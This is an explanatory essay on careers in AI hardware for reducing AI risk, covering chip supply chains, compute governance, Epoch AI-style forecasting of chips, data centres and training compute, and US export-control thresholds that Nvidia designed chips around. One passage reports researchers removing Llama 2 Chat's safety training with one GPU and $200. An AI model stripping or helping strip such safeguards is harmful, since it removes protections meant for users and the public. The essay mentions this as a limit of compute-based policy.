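# Careers in AI hardware as a way to reduce risks from advanced AI

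## What AI hardware is and why specialists in it might reduce risk

AI hardware is the equipment that developers use to train and run AI systems: specialised chips, the memory beside them, the links between them and the data centres that house them. Most people who work on it are trying to make it faster or cheaper. Since about 2020, a much smaller group has tried to use the same knowledge to lower the chance that advanced AI does very serious harm. Some forecast how quickly AI will improve. Others advise governments on which chips to let companies sell abroad, or work out how a company could prove what it did with its chips. A few look after the hardware of AI developers they believe are careful.

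*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists harms that advanced AI could cause, including mass surveillance, influence operations, biological weapons, threats to international stability, and damage from AI systems whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. The most extreme harms it lists are human disempowerment and extinction. Chip specialists try to influence who can build the most capable systems and whether outsiders can tell that they are being built, while researchers who study the models themselves work on making them behave better.

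### How AI systems use chips

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. In training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI computing goes to inference. An AI chip is a processor specialised for this kind of arithmetic, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU).

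AI computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by a chip's speed in FLOP per second gives the time one chip would need to complete it. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Sastry and colleagues assume that a real run achieves 30% of that speed, and that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On those assumptions, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and 20,000 of them would need about 39 days. At the rental price they use, about $5.60 per chip per hour, the run would cost roughly $100 million.

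Twenty thousand chips can finish the calculation in 39 days only if they work as one machine. Each chip handles part of it, and all of them have to exchange results constantly before they can continue, so a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. These links are called the interconnect. Their speed matters almost as much as the speed of the chips, and governments consider it whenever they try to decide which hardware is powerful enough to worry about.

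### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is a convenient example for tracing the supply chain of an AI chip. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but their supply chains are much the same.

Nvidia designs the chip, and other companies manufacture it. Nvidia's architects decide how to divide the silicon among arithmetic, storage and communication. Verification engineers simulate the circuit to find mistakes, which are expensive to fix once the chip has been made. Physical-design engineers then turn the logic into a layout of tens of billions of transistors, mostly with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google, which designs TPUs, is the best-known company that designs its own AI chips.

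The chip's layout goes to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it layer by layer on discs of silicon. Process engineers there try to raise the yield, which is the share of chips on each disc that work. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for chips this advanced, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build.

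A processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. To produce each word of an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights, and the reading is often slower than the arithmetic. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thin memory chips with wires running vertically through them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC sets the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base of very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The engineers who do this have to manage heat and keep joints from cracking when the materials they connect expand at different rates.

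Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the finished packages into servers. Nvidia's own design, the DGX H100, holds eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts, so the people at this stage know about power supplies, cooling and high-speed circuit boards. The server then goes to a data centre, where network engineers connect it to thousands of others and electrical and mechanical engineers keep the building running. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for renting such machines, and in 2024 most major developers of large models belonged to or had a partnership with one of the three. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

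### Does AI progress depend on compute?

The argument for this career starts with compute, the computing power that goes into AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Compute is a main input to AI progress, it is physical and countable, and very few firms make it. People who understand it are therefore well placed to forecast AI and to help govern it. Some steps in this argument are stronger than others.

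The evidence that compute matters is good. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more compute and data. Rich Sutton, an AI pioneer, observed that methods that simply exploit more computation have tended to beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers wrote in by hand. Developers have acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months in the decade or so before 2023. Developers also cannot easily make do with worse chips. *AI hardware*, a career review by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a 2020 estimate by the analyst Saif Khan that developers who use older AI chips face costs and delays at least ten times greater.

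Some AI advances and dangerous uses of AI need little compute, which limits the risks that hardware policy can address. Inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not take an unusual amount of compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about two hundred times less than GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, with one GPU and $200. A dangerous narrow model, or a dangerous modification of an existing one, may need so little hardware that people monitoring chips would not notice. Sastry and colleagues make this point too, and acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses the most compute, biases them towards finding compute important.

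So the first step holds for large general-purpose models at the frontier. It is a poor guide to much of the rest.

### Can governments count and control it?

The general case for compute governance, which means influencing AI by measuring, allocating or restricting compute, is that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. A chip can be in only one place at a time and do only so much work per second, and whoever holds it can cut off other users' access. Regulators can also leave ordinary computing alone, because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced worldwide in 2022.

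There are also probably few actors to monitor. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, a lead author of the compute paper, said it was an open question whether rules on large collections of chips were practical. But he guessed that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than a thousand chips for months at a time.

Governments regulate the uses of most products, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to do the same for AI. But they think that such regulation would come too late for the worst cases, which is a reason to regulate chips as well. A single copy of a finished model runs on modest hardware, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. Training, by contrast, is hard to hide. In *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's public summary of the paper, co-author Haydn Belfield compares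 training to uranium enrichment, a long and expensive process that a vital input has to go through.

Compute is somewhat harder to monitor than enriched uranium. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas the same cluster can train a chatbot or a weather model, and a satellite picture of the building does not show which. Most large data centres also run plenty of work unrelated to AI. Their owners often know little more about what is being run, because customers insist on privacy. Heim gives the example of Netflix, which rents from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, and trusts encryption to keep its business private. Cloud companies do know how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, and Heim thinks this information alone would help a lot. It would show that a very large training run took place, but very little about what the resulting model can do.

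The concentration of the supply chain is the property most likely to change. Countries that cannot buy chips have a strong reason to make their own, and export restrictions strengthen it. Some commentators took the advanced chip in Huawei's 2023 phones as a sign that American export controls were speeding up Chinese independence. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls of October 2022. Both could be right, and in either case nobody can count on a handful of firms controlling the supply chain's chokepoints for decades.

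### Does understanding chips help?

The last step of the argument, that one more engineer would make much of a difference to how well compute is governed, gets the least attention. It may be false even if compute is governable.

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. They could monitor AI development, for instance through a registry of AI chips or reports from cloud companies about very large training runs. They could steer compute towards defensive or publicly useful work. And they could enforce rules, which some proposals would do through the hardware itself, using chips that can't be joined into large clusters or that stop working when a licence lapses. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. They call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and leave out many of the engineering details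 on which its security would depend.

Those missing details are the best reason to think specialists are useful. Heim told Wiblin that policymakers "always love hardware" and assume that a mechanism in a chip will work, so he has to explain how bad computer security is. He said it took years of effort to make the iPhone as secure as it is. Specialists may do the most good by identifying proposals that will fail before governments rely on them.

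Often, though, compute policies fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold that drew directly on work about compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to any flaw in how compute was measured. Better understanding of compute can also be used in harmful ways. Monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and central control over compute can entrench whoever holds it. 80,000 Hours adds that shutting some countries out may raise geopolitical tension, and that people who join the chip industry may make AI chips cheaper and so speed up the technology they are worried about.

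People who understand AI hardware can make forecasts and rules better informed. Whether a better-informed rule reduces risk depends on the rule itself and on who applies it.

### Better algorithms and scattered training

The most serious challenge to the whole approach is that it may become less effective over time. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and a big training run has to happen in a big data centre. All three conditions are weakening. Programmers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, and each dollar buys more operations than it used to.

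If, for illustration, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a run that takes 20,000 chips now would take about 20 in ten years, even if chips never improved. Rob Wiblin raised the worry with Heim that in a decade or two a home computer might be able to do what once took a supercomputer, and that tracking every dangerous collection of chips would then be both impractical and invasive.

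If training could work over slow connections between sites, a developer could use several ordinary data centres instead of one enormous one, and inspectors would find them harder to identify. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought this might become practical. A company that split its run among five data centres would still have to buy or rent the chips, so there would be records of the sales or rentals. Such records would not help inspectors find a run spread across a million home gaming computers, but Sastry and colleagues considered training on that kind of network technically infeasible.

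The standard reply is that efficiency also helps the leaders. A better algorithm that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets the richest laboratories build a better one, so the most capable systems still require the most compute and come from a few developers whom a regulator can find. Heim further concluded that the early period, when only a few actors can train a given kind of system, gives governments time to prepare for when more actors can, and that defenders with the best models may be able to contain people with worse ones.

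This is a good answer for dangers that appear first in the newest models, but it does much less for dangers that arise once any model reaches a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is no safer because a more capable model exists elsewhere, unless that model is good at stopping pathogens. Wiblin and Heim sketched a future in which AI systems guard against each other too fast for humans to follow, and both found it more frightening than comforting. Control of compute probably delays some risks more than others, and its value to someone starting a career probably falls with each year they spend training for it.

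### Where the career idea comes from

The idea began as a hunch. Koehler (2020), in *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*, published a list in June of that year on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. She and her colleagues had asked six advisers which careers people undervalued, and had leaned towards including anything that came up twice. "Become an expert in AI hardware" was one entry, and it named four contributions that such a person might make:

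- forecasting AI progress more accurately, since hardware is an input that one can measure
- advising policymakers on the export, import and manufacture of specialised chips
- helping AI projects make credible promises by letting them show how much compute they use
- advising safety-oriented AI laboratories on hardware and meeting their needs for it

80,000 Hours published a version on its own site in August, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020), which added a pointer to the question of whether supporting AI laboratories could do harm. Both versions based the entry on what 80,000 Hours called a "commonsense argument": if AI matters a great deal and hardware matters to AI, then people who know hardware will find something useful to do, even if nobody can yet say what. In both, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had not looked into the area much and knew of no research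 that set out specific strategies.

A graduate student whose work was close to quantum-computing hardware read the entry, spent about 100 hours researching it, and posted the results on the same forum. The student turned each of the four contributions into possible jobs, from professional forecaster to chip-company engineer whom others could call with questions. The student's first impression was that forecasting already had enough people. A commenter who was making hardware forecasts disagreed, and complained that it was hard to get time with experts who thought beyond their own speciality.

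By 2023, the United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China, and researchers had begun to write about compute governance. That September, a full career review appeared, which 80,000 Hours had commissioned from Erich Grunewald. *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), records that he wrote the review as a contractor while working on compute governance at the institute. Grunewald kept forecasting and policy advice from the 2020 list and expanded its third item into several projects on monitoring compute and building security features into chips. He no longer listed supplying hardware to safety-minded laboratories as a separate contribution. He treated jobs at chip designers and cloud providers mainly as a way to gain skills and contacts, although he thought that some of the highest-impact jobs might be at the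 major AI companies.

In July 2026, the review was still labeled "Recommended", and 80,000 Hours lists hardware expert among its five AI-focused career paths. It advises people who already know AI hardware to consider moving into governance and policy soon, and suggests that those with a relevant degree but no experience might begin in industry. It is unsure whether people without that background should take up hardware, and it expects that most people will not suit the work. The analysis behind the label is older and still uses GPT-4 as its example of a frontier model. Its estimate of 13 to 32 full-time workers in the field with a focus on existential risk dates from mid-2023. The researchers Grunewald consulted at the time saw a strong need for such experts, but were less sure that the need would last another five years.

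## Forecasting AI progress from hardware trends

Forecasting came first on the 2020 list of what hardware experts might do. It is also the easiest of these jobs for outsiders to examine, because the research organisation Epoch AI, the best-known group doing it, publishes its data and most of its working. Its staff estimate how many AI chips companies sell, how much compute each large data centre holds and how much compute developers use to train their models, and they project these trends a few years ahead.

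Analysts have to estimate how much AI hardware is in use because companies publish few of the figures. Nvidia doesn't consistently break its sales down by chip, Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, and the deals under which AI developers rent data centres are often secret. Analysts work from company accounts, satellite pictures and building permits, and have to know how misleading each source can be.

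### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, and the total for the year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with that revenue, subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives have told investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

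The price is the weakest part of the estimate, because Nvidia rarely publishes one. For the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory, the analysts estimated a 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000 from press reports, other firms' estimates and a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At the lower price, $100 billion of revenue means 4 million chips, and at the higher price about 3.1 million. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and one breakdown put the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above that of the chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the chip price would overstate the number of chips.

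In late 2025, Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his figure corresponds to 3 million chips. The analysts' model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Hopper match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the analysts had raised their price assumptions partly in response to Huang's figures. Blackwell is the better test, and there the estimate was about 15% too low, for reasons the analysts could not fully explain. Measured against the unadjusted 6 million, it would have seemed more than half too low.

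Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for most of its estimates, with the upper bound typically about twice the lower. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Counting chips from the air

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres starts with buildings instead. Analysts look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the machines inside can draw:

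IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and used their model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost the same amount.

To estimate the number of chips, the analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. A DGX H100 server needs about 1.25 kilowatts for each of its eight chips, and the analysts add 14% for other computing equipment. A building with 142 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 100,000 H100s.

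Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its results have fallen between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence, but the analysts tuned the model on that evidence, so the comparison overstates its accuracy. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They compare several sources where they can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

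Misreading the equipment causes large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips. On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

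The arithmetic is public, but it is harder for outsiders to check how the images are interpreted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies and does not publish it.

### From chips to a training run

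To estimate the compute in a training run, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the time the run took, and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

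When Epoch AI summarised its findings in 2026, the largest training run it had identified was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. The table changes one input of the example at a time. The ranges for utilisation and days are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Result, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 71,000 to 140,000 | 2.4 to 4.8 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 2.6 to 4.3 × 10^26 |
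| Length of the run | 50 to 150 days | 1.7 to 5.1 × 10^26 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.4 or 6.8 × 10^26 |
| Share of the chips used for the run | 10% to 100% | 0.34 to 3.4 × 10^26 |

The range for the number of chips reflects a possible error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate. This error matters less than uncertainty about how long the run lasted, and much less than uncertainty about how many of the chips took part. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. Developers also use chips for experiments and for serving customers, so an analyst who assumed that a whole site was training one model could overestimate the training compute by a factor of ten. Reducing the number of chips to a tenth is the only change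 in the table that would bring the example below the 10^26 reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order.

Mistakes about number format are easier to avoid. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and an H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The real gain is probably less than double, because such runs tend to achieve a smaller share of the higher peak. Nvidia's data sheets usually list a speed that is doubled again, for "sparse" calculations that skip some of the zeros. Frontier training generally does not use these, so anyone who copies the headline number will overstate a run's compute by a factor of two.

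If a developer publishes the size of its model and of its training data, analysts can use those figures to make a second estimate of training compute. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). With 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a model that uses a trillion weights for each token could train on about 57 trillion tokens. If the two estimates differ widely, one of the inputs is wrong.

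### The trends up to late 2026

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they first ran. They think their data covers only 10–20% of global capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has since tracked the largest sites, and other Epoch AI pages cover chip sales and training runs.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period | Source |
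|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019 to March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Their hardware cost | 1.9× | 2019 to March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Their power needs | 2.0× | 2019 to March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Compute at the largest single site | 3.3× (doubling every 7 months) | August 2024 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest single site | 2.3× (doubling every 10 months) | mid-2024 to September 2026 | Epoch AI |
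| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× (doubling every 9 months) | 2024 to October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

The leading supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power. By late 2026 the second-largest site, OpenAI's in Abilene, had the computing power of just over a million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

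Most of the growth in performance came from companies spending more money and using more electricity. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar of hardware grew by a factor of only about 1.3. Energy efficiency improved at about the same rate. If spending on the leading machine stopped rising and performance per dollar kept improving as before, its performance would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

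Training compute has grown faster than the machines because developers have also been running them for longer. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading company-owned machines, measured in whichever number format is fastest, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, while the length of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 1.4. Together these imply that training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, which agrees with an earlier estimate. Neither longer runs nor shorter number formats can keep adding to growth for long. At this rate, a 100-day run would grow to about a year and a half after five years, and the developer would probably have done better to wait for faster chips. A developer that has moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers cannot repeat that gain. Extending the fivefold trend to 2030 therefore assumes that other inputs will grow faster than they have so far.

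### What could slow the growth

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, while processor silicon did not. TSMC could make more processors than it or others could finish, so a forecast based only on its silicon output would have been too high for that year. Such a forecast would also have missed a possible sign of stockpiling in the memory data. In a model described in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, unidentified buyers took about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new export controls.

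Pilz and colleagues thought electricity was the constraint most likely to limit growth. If their trends continue to June 2030, a leading supercomputer would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They judged that chip production and investment could probably grow that far, but no existing industrial site uses close to that much power. Developers might avoid this limit by splitting training among several locations. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that training one leading model will require more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. They also forecast that AI's total power capacity in the United States will exceed 50 gigawatts by then, up from around 5 when the forecast appeared.

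People disagreed in 2026 about whether growth was already slowing, and Epoch AI published evidence for both answers. In October, it reported that the compute in newly sold chips was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant. In June, it had calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can sustain that for a while, but only by borrowing or drawing on savings.

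A lull in Nvidia's recorded sales could reflect timing rather than a slowdown, because the company was between generations of chips and by the end of July had not yet recorded any sales of its next one, Rubin. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which gives companies a reason to keep building. In August, a case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's newsletter concluded that lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

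Much of this disagreement concerns the world's total compute, but the most capable models depend on how much a few developers can get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A developer's compute can grow faster than the total if the developer takes a larger share, but not indefinitely. A developer that began with a tenth of the world's compute and grew 4 times a year, while the total grew 2.5 times, would need all of it in about five years. So a slowdown in chip sales might take several years to slow the growth of the largest training runs, and forecasts for 2028 are much more reliable than forecasts for 2032.

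### From compute to what models can do

A forecast of compute is useful for reducing risk only if it says something about what AI systems will be able to do. Scaling laws provide part of the connection. In a common form, a model's error at predicting text is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to smaller training runs. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above E, and a hundred times removes about 21%. At five times a year, developers gain a factor of ten in compute about every 17 months.

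The law predicts the error on the training task, but people who worry about AI want to know about specific abilities, such as whether a model can find flaws in software or help to design a pathogen. A modest drop in the average error might come with a large gain in one ability and none in another. 80,000 Hours points to work by Owen (2023) suggesting that training compute alone can predict future models' scores on various benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But a score that combines many abilities can hide large differences between them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on an index that combines many benchmarks, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also had the highest score ever on mathematics, but Fable was three points ahead on software engineering. Nobody could have predicted from training compute alone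 which model would be better at each subject.

Better algorithms weaken the link between hardware and AI progress. Forecasters often convert algorithmic progress into "effective compute", so that a method that halves the FLOP needed for a result counts the same as twice as many chips, but nobody can measure this conversion well. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Hardware performance per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year, so most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, such as better training methods, smaller models or lower profits. The 9 to 900 range is for running models, not training them, so it would be wrong to use it in a forecast of training. Even so, with estimates that far apart, counting chips carefully removes only a small part of the uncertainty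 about what models will be able to do.

AI progress also depends on the compute used to run models. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and often do better with more compute, so a model's abilities are no longer fixed when training ends. Its owner can spend more on each question or run more copies. Counting FLOP understates how quickly this is becoming cheaper, because a measure of peak arithmetic misses improvements such as those in memory. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) launched estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and serving users, the split that forecasts of this kind most need.

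### What someone who knows chips adds

The best-known early attempt to forecast from hardware trends when advanced AI might arrive is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, partly by comparing the system with the human brain. She then projected the price of compute, how much developers would be willing to spend and the progress of algorithms to estimate the probability, for each year, that someone could afford a large enough training run. Hardware trends were one of the more measurable inputs. The compute required was far more uncertain, and chip expertise does not help much in estimating it.

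The hardware forecaster who disagreed with the graduate student on the forum admired Cotra's report but thought its treatment of prices needed improvement. It used the sale prices of chips, which leave out electricity, networking, storage and the building. These prices also include the seller's profit, so they are a poor guide to costs for a company like Google that designs its own chips. The report also did not use the semiconductor industry's forecasts, which were very pessimistic about how much more energy-efficient ordinary chips could become.

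Later data supports these complaints. Epoch AI now puts the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. The whole site draws about 2 to 2.5 times as much power as its chips. Epoch AI also estimates that one of Nvidia's B200 chips costs about $6,400 to make, so it would sell for $25,600 at a 75% gross margin and $12,800 at a 50% margin. Strong competition could therefore halve the price of compute without any improvement in technology, and a forecaster who looked only at prices would mistake this for faster technical progress.

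Danny Hernandez, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that he would most like to see hardware forecasting done by people who had spent a while building chips. "I think there aren't that many of those people," he said. Generalists can extrapolate past trends as well as anyone, but someone who has designed or made chips is more likely to know that memory will run short before silicon does, that a number on a data sheet assumes sparse calculations, or that the fans on a roof belong to a condenser. A good generalist can learn many of these facts by asking experts who have time to help. An engineer who answers such questions for a few hours a month, while keeping an ordinary job, may provide much of the knowledge that forecasters lack.

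It is harder to show that the forecasts have changed anything. Epoch AI advertises that leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind and governments trust its work, but they could trust it without basing any decisions on it. EPRI's involvement in the power forecast suggests that people who advise electricity companies take the subject seriously, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use such data to plan their grids. Neither is evidence that a forecast changed which power lines a utility built or what rules a government wrote. The closest thing to an example is the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, which relied on people being able to estimate training compute. Officials used that measure, but it is unclear whether any projection of it influenced them.

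## Setting the performance limits in chip export rules

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China based on the chips' performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, chooses the performance measures and sets the limits. This is hard because exporters need numbers they can check against a data sheet, but chip designers can use the same numbers to work out exactly what they may still sell. Nvidia twice built chips to fit the published limits, and both times the limits allowed it to keep much of what made the restricted chips useful.

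### The 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800. The bureau told applicants to expect a refusal in most cases.

The processing score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS now calls this total processing performance (TPP). For three Nvidia chips working with 16-bit numbers, it comes to:

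- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, and the H20 is a later model for the Chinese market.

Multiplying by the bit length stops the choice of number format from changing the result much. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its score is about the same either way. BIS tells exporters to use the highest score a chip reaches in any format, at the highest speed its maker claims, but they must ignore the doubled "sparse" speeds in Nvidia's data sheets. If sparse speeds counted, the A100's speed of 624 would have given it a score of 9,984, and a chip with half its real performance would have been over the limit.

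The A100 exceeds the processing limit by 4% and meets the 600-gigabyte-per-second limit exactly. Officials appear to have based the limits on the A100, the best chip then in wide use.

### How the A800 and H800 got through

BIS sensibly considered the speed of the links between chips, because slow links leave processors idle during large training runs. But the rule covered only chips that reached both the processing limit and the link-speed limit, so a designer could avoid it by slowing the links without changing the processor.

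Nvidia did this within months. The A800 was an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800 kept the H100's processing speed, but its links were cut from 900 to 400. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a guide to careers for people with technical backgrounds, opens with this episode as an example of how a policy with wide support can fail because of a technical definition.

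Slower links between chips hinder developers, but less than one would expect from the raw speeds. Programmers can have chips calculate while data is in transit, or divide a model so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did both when it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. V3 was competitive with good American models of the time, so the 2022 limits had let through hardware adequate for training.

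### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped considering the speed of the links between chips. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that any chip above the existing processing limit would need a licence, with an exemption for consumer products. This covered the A800 and H800 because they had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the chips they were based on.

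Without a limit on links, though, a buyer could connect a large number of small chips, each with a TPP under 4,800. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that BIS wanted to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total power. It therefore added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

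A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A designer can get below the density limit by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but then each unit of performance costs more to make.

BIS also created a band of slightly weaker chips that companies could sell after notifying the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) called this the "grey zone". The band covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

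Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, just low enough to fall outside both parts of the band, almost certainly by design.

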